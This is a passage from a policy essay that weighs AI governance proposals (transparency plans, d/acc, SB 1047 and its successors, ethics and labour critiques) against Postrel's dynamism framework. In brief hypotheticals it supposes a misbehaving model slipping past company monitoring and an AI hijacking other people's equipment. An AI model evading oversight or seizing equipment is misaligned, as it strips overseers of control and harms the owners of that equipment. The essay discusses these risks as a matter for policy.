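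Kokotajlo suggests that companies publish their best internal test results once their systems reach a set level, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models they use internally. They would also publish a safety case, a written explanation of why they think they aren't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission. He expects this to put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into checking for mistakes, but concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions. That is a large concession, because finding a mistake only helps if a court, customer, legislature or rival can act on it in time.

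*AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo wrote with many co-authors, is more ambitious. Lawfare describes it as a roadmap for delaying superintelligence. In the supplement *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, the United States and China agree to slow down and inspect each other's data centres. Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments become public immediately, and anybody can buy computing time where the research happens. The model weights stay in the data centres, protected by a cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data. The plan includes a very rough guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14% under the tightest security. It accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret projects.

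Total openness would also remove much of the reward for inventing a better algorithm, since every competitor would have it immediately. The plan presents this as an advantage, but in most industries a dynamist would call it a serious drawback. The two governments would also limit the pace of research and decide which algorithms to allow, leaving builders with little of the broad freedom the plan gives critics.

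### Which of Postrel's rules these proposals fit

Toner matched several policies to Postrel's five characteristics of dynamist rules. Transparency gives people better information to act on, makes it easier for companies to make commitments, and helps critics. She thinks whistleblower protections do the same. Third-party audits help create and enforce commitments, and an ecosystem of auditors could also become a framework in which people develop narrower rules. Open models let people test and adapt AI using their own knowledge, though she makes an exception for the most advanced ones.

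She matched nothing to the second characteristic, which concerns simple units that people can combine in many ways. Open models seem to fit it well because users can build things with them that the makers never imagined, which also makes the models hard to keep safe.

Konwinski (2026) makes a related case for openness in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects that a handful of companies are coming to decide who can work on the most advanced models. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies, though he doesn't want openness at all costs.

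Toner also likes defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means building technologies that help with the problems other technologies cause. But she admits that she can't easily map it onto Postrel's five characteristics, probably because Postrel was describing rules, while d/acc is mostly a choice about what to build. A company that makes smoke alarms isn't proposing a rule for anyone else. The question of dynamism or stasis arises only when a government starts favouring some technologies over others.

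### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The term d/acc comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin (2023) begins *My techno-optimism* by arguing that technology has brought such large benefits that delaying progress by even a decade can do great harm. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that the two world wars look like brief dips on the chart. But he doesn't think the pursuit of profit will automatically choose the best technologies, and he notes that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He thinks the choice of direction matters even more for AI, which he regards as a new type of mind that could overtake ours.

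He therefore wants people to speed up technologies that protect, and he looks for them in four areas:

- **Physical resilience**, such as satellite internet that keeps working during a war.
- **Protection from disease**, including air filtering, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines with open-source designs that local laboratories can make.
- **Computer security**, including cryptography that lets somebody prove they are a citizen without revealing which one.
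- **Defence against misinformation**, such as Community Notes, which adds a note to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

Buterin prefers defensive technology because it reduces the need for anyone to control other people. If buildings have clean air and vaccines arrive quickly, a government has less reason to impose mandates during a pandemic. He also argues that freer forms of government survive better where attack is difficult, and cites Switzerland's mountains as an example. Where attack is easy, he expects conflict until someone takes charge as protector and stays in power. The Swiss example is only suggestive, since mountains have sheltered despots too. The point about mandates is a good one, and it gives dynamists who dislike coercion a reason to fund air filters.

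Decentralisation matters to Buterin because the institutions meant to protect people may be the source of the danger. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, gives the example of Covid, when governments had funded risky virus research that may have started the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. In 2023 his example was OpenAI's board, which included Toner. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and at first refused to explain its reasons in detail. Toner has since said that the board acted because Altman was not consistently candid, but Buterin's complaint was that a few people had made a momentous decision based on secret information.

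Before writing the 2023 essay, Buterin ran polls asking whether people would rather let one body monopolise a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, or delay it by ten years. Respondents overwhelmingly chose the delay, on three platforms and with three different candidates for the monopoly. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls are not a fair sample, but the result is a reason to apply Postrel's categories carefully. Somebody who strongly distrusts central power may prefer a ban to a licence, because a ban leaves nobody in possession of the technology.

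### Who pays for the defences?

People may not build enough defensive technology. The forum post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that d/acc relies on people continuing to approve of those who build defensively, perhaps for centuries, even though incentives often shape culture. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) treats the problem as an economic one and asks when markets supply too little safety.

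Markets do well when customers can see the danger immediately. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer planes. Markets do badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread across many people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. This removed the obvious danger but damaged the ozone layer, and fixing that took decades of research and an international treaty.

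Nielsen thinks AI companies have good commercial reasons to make their models helpful and well behaved, but much less reason to pay for protection against dangers to everybody. Worse, a well-behaved model sells better, which speeds up the development of more powerful ones. He calls the alternative, in which safety advances along with capabilities, "coceleration". His definition of safety includes institutions and treaties as well as the design of AI systems.

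Soon after Buterin's first essay, Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay didn't specify how to change the market so that people would build the right things. Buterin has since proposed "deep funding", a way of dividing money between public projects. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Anyone can then enter an AI model that extends those judgments to thousands of other projects, and the models that agree best with the jurors determine who gets paid. Because it has no central planner and lets rival models compete, deep funding fits Postrel's idea of dynamism better than a government list of approved technologies would.

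Nielsen expects people, helped by superintelligent AI, to discover cheap and simple "recipes for ruin", and he fears that some will work whatever protections exist. One might be a recipe for an easily made machine that copies itself out of control. The only protection against such a recipe might be to suppress the research that leads to it. It would be one of Bostrom's black balls, and d/acc can't do much about those. D/acc is more useful against Toner's grey balls, where preparation makes a difference.

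The other difficulty is that superintelligence might arrive too soon for better vaccines and software to matter. Buterin said the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from safety advocates who thought superintelligence might be only a few years away. In response, he supported legal liability, mainly for users of AI but also for the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He suggested extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

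If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would build a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The signatures would apply to every chip or to none, so an army couldn't get an exemption. This equal treatment is a dynamist feature, but any one of the three bodies could halt nearly all advanced AI by not signing. That conflicts with Buterin's philosophy, which is built around avoiding central control. He regards both liability and the chip controls as temporary, since he expects a laptop to do in five years what a supercomputer does today.

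### From SB 1047 to compulsory audits

Legislators have mostly concentrated on disclosure. California made the first major attempt in 2024 with SB 1047. Its final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

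Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan with sensitive details removed. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents, for which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* gives a deadline of 72 hours. They would have faced penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for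 later violations.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division. According to the law firm Foley, its powers included reviewing developers' certifications, advising the attorney general about violations and making rules for open-source AI. Legislators dropped the division. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that this left a nine-member board, which would issue regulations on audits, adjust the computing thresholds and publish non-binding guidance. The change made the bill considerably less technocratic, because developers would have decided for themselves whether a release was reasonable and defended the decision in court if necessary.

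Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, but he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That describes much of the bill fairly but omits its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

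Buterin didn't think the bill threatened open-source AI, but he came to think, much as Newsom did, that it was too closely tailored to the AI of the day. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Postrel criticises stasists for writing rules as if technology won't change, and the threshold was a good example.

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers but doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. The maximum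 penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a harmful first violation would have been at least $10 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

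States with different laws could in principle act as the competing frameworks that Postrel wants, but a company that offers the same model across the country has to meet the strictest requirement on each point, so it can't choose between the states' laws. Federal efforts to override state AI laws would end even this limited competition if they succeed.

### Evaluators invited by the companies

A company can also let outsiders examine its models when no law requires it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, has evaluated models from OpenAI.

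An evaluator who worked inside a company could see more than one who only tested a finished model. Suppose the company reported that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, and confidential examples led the evaluator to doubt it. Publishing that doubt would give readers important information missing from the company's account. But if the company could redact the examples, readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence for it.

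Government examiners work inside large banks too, but they have legal authority to be there, whereas a company that invites evaluators can presumably stop inviting them. Several evaluators with different methods are better for criticism than one official inspector, as long as they don't lose access for writing critical reports.

### Do disclosure duties become permission systems?

The table applies the four questions to these measures.

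| Measure | Outcome or process | Who decides | Permission or answering for harm | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Open process | Developers, under a state standard | No prior approval, but no unreasonably risky releases | Auditors, whistleblowers and courts |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Open process | Developers | No prior approval | Outsiders see some of the evidence; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
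| Evaluators invited by companies | Open process | The company | No permission needed | Outside criticism, as far as the company allows it |
| d/acc | Favours defence, otherwise open | Many builders and funders | Liability | Yes |
| Buterin's chip pause | Open process after a delay | Three international bodies | A new permission every week | Only if all three sign |
| *AI 2040* transparency | Delays superintelligence | The American and Chinese governments | Limits set in advance | Anyone can criticise; governments change the limits |

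The state laws are mostly dynamist, but a critic can object that they won't stay that way. Once companies have to publish a safety plan, legislators can specify what it must contain, then require an auditor to check it, and finally forbid release until the auditor is satisfied. There is some evidence for this. Illinois added compulsory audits less than a year after California's disclosure law took effect, and the Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to get approval before release. But California moved the other way with SB 53, which demands much less than SB 1047 did. An audit requirement stays dynamist as long as a company may release a model that its auditor has criticised, because customers, courts and rivals can then use the audit's findings as they see fit. If release depends on the auditor's approval, the auditor is in effect issuing licences.

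Critics also worry that such rules protect the largest companies, which can easily afford the lawyers and auditors. The $500 million revenue threshold addresses this concern well, because start-ups escape the main duties until they are no longer small. But it makes Newsom's objection harder to answer, because a small company could build a dangerous model without having to publish a safety framework. Lowering the threshold to cover that company would impose the same costs on hundreds of harmless competitors.

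## Are AI ethics researchers and labour critics reactionaries?

AI ethics researchers were asking companies to document their systems several years before any state required a safety framework, and they had quite different harms in mind. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The companies soon released more accurate versions. Criticism that leads makers to fix a fault is the kind of feedback Postrel's theory depends on, though she regards nearly all social critics as stasists.

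### Who is harmed and who decides

The camp's best-known paper is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. Gebru and Mitchell led AI ethics research at Google and lost their jobs there during the dispute over the paper. The four asked whether language models could be too big. They argued that training the models used a great deal of energy, and that the people who would suffer most from climate change were among the least likely to benefit. Companies also gathered text from the web faster than anyone could examine it, so they didn't know how much abuse and prejudice they were training their models on. The four also warned that readers would take the fluent output to mean something, when the model was stitching together likely sequences of words, like a parrot.

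The "stochastic parrot" metaphor poorly describes what today's models can do. But the complaints about data don't depend on it, since a very capable model can still repeat the prejudices in its training text. Gebru and her colleagues also proposed fairly modest remedies. They wanted researchers to consider the expense and environmental impact before they started, to choose and document their data, and to look for approaches other than ever larger models.

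When the organisers of the 2023 pause letter cited the paper, all four objected. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after Google, published their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which said that AI is already causing harm and that these harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's ideas, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

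The phrase about people and corporations is central to the ethics camp's case. If a company sells faulty software to a welfare office, somebody at the company made that decision and can be held responsible for it. Describing the danger as a machine that escapes control puts the blame on the machine instead.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the argument in a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping movements whose members hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits, or who give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements supply much of the money and motive for building artificial general intelligence. In their view,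 promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both help the same small group win funding and influence, while the harms fall on other people.

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Engineers normally say what a product is for and test whether it does that safely, but nobody can write such a specification for a system like this. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build narrow systems with a defined purpose instead.

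Gebru and Torres's historical argument is much weaker than their engineering argument. A belief can be true even if its origins are ugly, and the TESCREAL label covers both accelerationists who want superintelligence soon and safety advocates who want governments to forbid it. The engineering argument leads Gebru and Torres to a position close to Aguirre's Tool AI, although he belongs to the camp they attack.

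The evidence is mixed on whether talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophes but not discrimination, which supports the complaint. But legislators can pass more than one law, and safety research hasn't crowded ethics out of the big AI conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. These counts don't measure funding or influence on politicians.

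### Rights, redress and permission

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) identifies subjects that appear almost only in ethics research, such as software that manages workers, data that companies collect without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. It also finds that ethics researchers treat governance mainly as a way to establish who is liable, whereas safety researchers care more about technical reliability.

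The table puts the four questions to the main demands of ethics researchers and labour critics.

| Demand | Outcome or process | Who decides | Permission or answering for harm | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation of data and models | Open process | Developers, to a common standard | No permission needed | Critics can find mistakes more easily |
| Liability and a right to appeal | Open process | Courts and tribunals, case by case | Answering for harm | Yes |
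| Consent to train on someone's work | Open process | Each owner | The owner's permission first | Developers can go to other owners |
| Bargaining over AI at work | Open process | An employer and its workers | Notice and negotiation first | Other firms can do it differently |
| Bans on particular uses | Rules out one use | Legislatures, often local ones | No permission available for that use | Places without the ban offer a comparison |
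| Proof of safety before release | Open process | A regulator | Permission first | Only if the regulator agrees |

Documentation, liability and appeals are dynamist in nearly every respect. Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" for training data, modelled on those that come with electronic components. A resistor's maker doesn't know what customers will build with it, but can say what voltage it will withstand. Datasheets therefore suit Postrel's preference for generic units that people can combine in ways nobody planned.

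The demand for narrow systems fits dynamism much less well. The internet's designers couldn't have tested their protocols against everything people later built on them. Gebru and Torres largely offer "build narrow systems" as advice to engineers, which everyone is free to ignore. If it became law, an official would have to decide which purposes were narrow enough.

Consent is harder to classify. It requires permission in advance, but millions of separate owners can each grant it, and Postrel objects mainly to permission from a central authority. A dynamist might still worry that if developers had to strike a deal with every illustrator and novelist, perhaps only the largest companies could afford to train a model. Postrel's book takes no position on intellectual property, so her scheme doesn't settle the matter.

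Bans on particular uses are stricter but narrow. If one city forbids its police to use facial recognition, another city can still try it, and residents of both can compare the results. Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, asked when, if ever, synthetic text is "safe, appropriate, and desirable", and the answer can be different for a medical leaflet and a party game.

The demand for proof of safety before release is clearly technocratic. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommended in 2023 that companies be required to show they aren't doing harm, rather than leaving the public to discover it afterwards. David Kessler put the same burden on the makers of breast implants. AI Now's demand still comes from a complaint about control, since it wants companies to answer to the public and isn't trying to restore an earlier way of life.

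Participation can be dynamist or stasist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers are almost alone in discussing methods that involve the people a system affects. Asking blind users to help design software is dynamist, because the company learns things its engineers didn't know. Requiring every affected group to approve the software would give the people with the most time for meetings the veto that Postrel criticised in the Port Huron Statement.

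### What the Luddites wanted

The AI critics most likely to be reactionaries are artists who want nothing to do with generative AI and people who call themselves Luddites. Pethokoukis (2022), in *Virginia Postrel*, credits Postrel's 1998 book with describing the "stasist" view behind Luddism. That description fits Kirkpatrick Sale, who smashed a computer with a sledgehammer, but Postrel repeatedly exempts the original Luddite weavers. She told Lindsey (2026), in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*, that they "were not idealists" and only wanted to keep their jobs.

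Lindsey thought Americans fear AI because they dread a life without work, even with an income from the government. Postrel replied that this was a worry for intellectuals and that most people were wondering how they would pay the mortgage. If she is right, we can tell very little about whether someone is a stasist from their fear of losing a job to AI, and more from what they ask for.

In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has written a sympathetic history of the Luddites, says that cloth workers, including weavers and knitters, went to Parliament in the early 1800s. They wanted it to enforce old laws that required a seven-year apprenticeship and set standards for cloth. They also wanted a minimum wage and an end to paying workers in goods, and there were proposals to tax machine-made cloth and spend some of the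 money on supporting workers. Parliament turned them down and repealed the old laws.

Some of these demands were far more stasist than others. The apprenticeship law kept newcomers out of the trade, much as the test in pincurls nearly kept Vidal Sassoon out of New York. The cloth tax resembles the carbon tax that Postrel thought might be sound, because a manufacturer could pay it and keep operating. The standards for cloth fall in between. Knitters hated the wide frame, a machine for making stockings from pieces stitched together, partly because the seams soon gave way. But customers can judge stockings for themselves, and some who couldn't afford a good pair may have been glad to buy a poorly made one.

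Merchant has collected accounts from hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has changed. Illustrators, copywriters and translators are among the worst hit. Many illustrators pay their rent by making pictures for companies' internal presentations, where a manager may settle for an AI image that is 60% or 70% as good. Translators now often correct a machine's output, which employers use as a reason to pay them less. Merchant acknowledges that the people who reply to him are mostly those with something to complain about, so their accounts can't show how common these losses are.

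He doesn't want to get rid of the technology. He uses Google Translate in France, and he is pleased that a phone can read a Japanese menu, since few tourists would have hired an interpreter for that. He wants workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI, and he thinks union contracts are the place to start. He cites the PEN Guild, a journalists' union whose contract requires managers to give notice before they bring in AI that would seriously affect its members' work. He says management has broken the agreement and the two sides have been disputing it through official channels.

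Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant, raised the best objection, that customers often prefer the cheap version. Bateman loves his neighbourhood's cooperative grocery, where the staff are well paid and never seem to leave, but he has started going to the supermarket because the cooperative is so expensive. Merchant concedes that workshops under workers' control might have produced less cloth than factories did, but says he would be happy with "less cheap crap". That is a matter of taste, and buyers who disagree have no say in the bargaining. They can go elsewhere as long as each contract binds only one employer. If the law applied the same terms to a whole trade, they would work more like the apprenticeship rule.

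Merchant's case also contains some nostalgia. He looks back approvingly on the car factories of sixty or seventy years ago, whose workers could afford houses and had good pensions. Postrel rejects such nostalgia, and told Lindsey that the idea of meaningful lives on the assembly line is "just nonsense". Few people had such jobs, and a teacher of hers who worked summers in a Michigan car plant said that bored workers deliberately wrecked some of the cars. But the two disagree less than it seems, because Merchant admires how the gains were shared and Postrel thinks any good lives came from the pay.

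### Artists, lawsuits and the bubble

Many artists who oppose generative AI ask for consent, credit and compensation, which are claims about property. Some have sued, and must persuade a judge that a company broke an existing law. Such lawsuits are very different from a system of prior approval, though a large enough award could still put a developer out of business.

Matthew Butterick, a writer, lawyer and type designer, discovered in 2022 that AI companies had trained on his work, and he started the first lawsuits over the practice. He argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI will gradually erode liberal democracy even if it works exactly as intended and nobody misuses it. Citizens have political influence partly because the economy needs their labour. If AI replaces that labour, wealth becomes more concentrated and the people who are no longer needed lose political influence. The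 government would also be short of money, since income and payroll taxes supplied 84% of federal revenue in 2023.

Butterick borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. The mechanical tomato harvester worked very well, but only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. Winner argued that the best time to make choices about a technology is before it spreads, because investment and habit later make it hard to change.

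This advice is the most stasist part of Butterick's case, because people would have to decide about a machine before learning what it does. But a dynamist has reason to care about the growers, since four thousand of them can try more things than six hundred, and citizens without economic leverage have little power to correct anyone. Butterick also describes liberal democracy as offering "a process, not a result", which is close to Postrel's own view.

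The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow sounds more destructive. In automation theory, a centaur is a person whom a machine assists. Doctorow calls a worker whom the machine drives, such as a courier under constant surveillance, a reverse centaur. According to Salon (2026), he thinks the only solution is to pop the AI bubble and salvage what people can still use. If investors pop it by selling their shares, the market will have corrected itself, and salvaging the useful parts wouldn't restore the world as it was before.

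Some artists think a picture without a human maker is worthless or degrading, even if the company paid fairly for its training data, and would prefer a world without such pictures. That is a reactionary complaint in Postrel's sense, but it leads to a reactionary policy only if they want the law to keep AI pictures from everyone else. An artist who refuses to use AI, or who sells work under a "human-made" label, competes with AI pictures and leaves the choice to the buyer.

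### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sharp critics of current AI, but they reject licences for AI models altogether. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a hospital program for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The program had done well in testing because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor suspected sepsis.

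Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity, which transformed the economy, but slowly and under human control. A laboratory can improve an AI method suddenly, but businesses still have to turn it into products and people have to reorganise their work around them. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

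They therefore recommend resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage when something goes wrong. These include reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers, better defences against cyberattack, and open models that many people can study and use. They oppose nonproliferation, which covers licences to build models and bans on releasing them openly, for several reasons:

- The knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily more draconian.
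- If most products depend on a few approved models, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.
- A liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they put the forecasts of AI catastrophe in that category.

Narayanan and Kapoor do well on all four questions. They want control to rest at the lowest practical level, where possible with the people who use AI. They suggest that regulators should compete with one another, which is close to Postrel's idea of competing sets of rules. Like her, they worry that regulation freezes categories too early. A law that classifies all insurance software as "high-risk", for instance, treats a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that refuses claims.

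They aren't libertarians, though. They say that governments "can and must" regulate new uses with serious consequences, and they mention the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices without Postrel's hostility to that agency. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or the displacement of workers. An ethics researcher could therefore accept nearly everything they say about superintelligence and still want most of the measures in the table.

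Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends heavily on the forecast for AI. They admit that open models and wider competition might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, disputes six of their claims, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for rapid progress in AI methods, so such progress doesn't refute them by itself, but it leaves less time to build the defences they want.

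The 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, complains that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because it is easier to justify acting against AI companies than across society as a whole. It predicts that if this continues, governments will be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. If dynamists oppose licences but won't pay for defences, governments may therefore impose licences anyway.

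### Are safety and ethics really two camps?

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise AI's present failures and argue against the safety camp, but they don't share Gebru's politics or support all her remedies, so it's unclear how well defined the camps are. Two recent studies tried to measure the divide between safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of those papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, and conclude that the schism is "a structural reality".

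Roytburg and Miller's own classification undermines that figure. It puts 51% of those 4,564 researchers in neither field, because their papers contained keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with each other, as were 68.2% of ethics researchers'. Those two rates give an overall figure of 83.1% if the calculation includes only these two groups. They therefore seem to have left out the mixed researchers or assigned them to one of the two fields.

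They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, and took this as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with safety or ethics. A different measure gives better evidence of a gap between the fields, though a moderate one. Chains of up to five collaborations linked 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

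Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers wrote about each other in 3,555 papers. Half the papers came from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety laboratories, individual safety researchers and an earlier collection. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it addressed the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored low on both counted as "disengaged", and this group made up 95.4% of the total. Of the other 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much argument, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the attacks (1.48% of their papers) and safety researchers wrote 6 (0.34%).

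The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores don't distinguish a refusal from a paper on another subject. Someone who studies how altered images fool a classifier has little reason to discuss biased lending. The scores are also rather uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was only moderate (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures aren't an independent check. They also assumed from the start that there were two fields, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

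Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, avoided that assumption. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, grouping them by whether their work was technical, sociotechnical, about governance or about norms. Technical researchers placed less value on studies with human subjects and worked less often with people from other disciplines. Most participants came through a conference designed to bring safety and ethics together, so the sample probably understates the distance between the two fields. Even so, part of what looks like a political quarrel may come from differences in training, since some researchers trained in computer science and others trained to interview workers.

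None of these researchers asked whether the people they studied preferred to regulate AI through licences or lawsuits. Two people may never cite each other and still want the same disclosure law. Narayanan and Kapoor share AI Now's low opinion of many AI products, but they think it is a mistake to make companies prove in advance that a model is safe.

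## Are religious and traditionalist critics reactionaries?

Religious and traditionalist critics object to some AI systems that work well and that people are happy to use. If a lonely man talks to a safe, accurate chatbot every evening, a safety researcher may have no objection, but a priest might still think something had gone badly wrong.

Religious and traditionalist critics make three kinds of demand, and many make more than one. Some want to restore a past order, such as a country of small farms. Some want change to serve a stated purpose, such as human dignity. Many want to ban particular uses of technology, such as weapons that choose their own targets. Only the wish to restore a past order is reactionary in Postrel's sense. A stated purpose becomes technocratic if an authority imposes it on everyone, while a ban on one use may leave other development unrestricted.

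### Why free choice might not be enough

The man's choice of the chatbot affects other people too, so pointing out that he chose it doesn't fully answer the priest. If he stays at home, his neighbour has one person fewer to talk to at the pub, and if enough people stay at home, the pub closes. Each of them may have chosen sensibly, but together they have removed an option that some of them would have liked to keep.

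Choices also shape the person who makes them. The French novelist Georges Bernanos warned that the danger lay less in machines than in the growing number of people who learn from childhood to want only what machines can give. If he was right, the popularity of chatbots among people who grew up with them is poor evidence that chatbots are good for them. The argument is strongest for children. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by two Vatican departments, quotes Bernanos and warns that children who talk to chatbots could learn to treat people as services, and to see a teacher as a dispenser of information.

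Some activities are valuable because people do them themselves. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a 2026 magazine essay, argues that earlier machines took over jobs and products, whereas AI also takes over thinking and learning. A historian who spends months in an archive comes to understand the period as well as finding the documents. The essay predicts that people won't think or create once they have no reason to. That seems too gloomy. Postrel told Lindsey that the idea of running for exercise goes back to the 1970s, long after most Americans had cars, and chess is thriving although a phone can beat the world champion. But most people never took up running, and it would be a serious loss if reasoning, which everybody has had to practise, survived only as a hobby for enthusiasts.

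The critics' case is weaker when no human alternative is available. A machine may be a poor substitute for an attentive doctor, but many patients would be comparing it with a six-month wait. If free choice isn't enough, somebody has to decide which choices to override, and Postrel worries mainly about who gets that power.

People can sometimes protect a shared good without giving anyone the power to override them. In the American "Wait Until 8th" pledge, parents promise not to give a child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed, so parents who would give in if their child were the only one without a phone can hold out together. Parents could make a similar pledge about AI companions. Postrel told Kabaservice that a dynamic society has to let people make commitments, because nobody likes progress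 that sweeps away everything they have known and loved.

### What the Vatican wants

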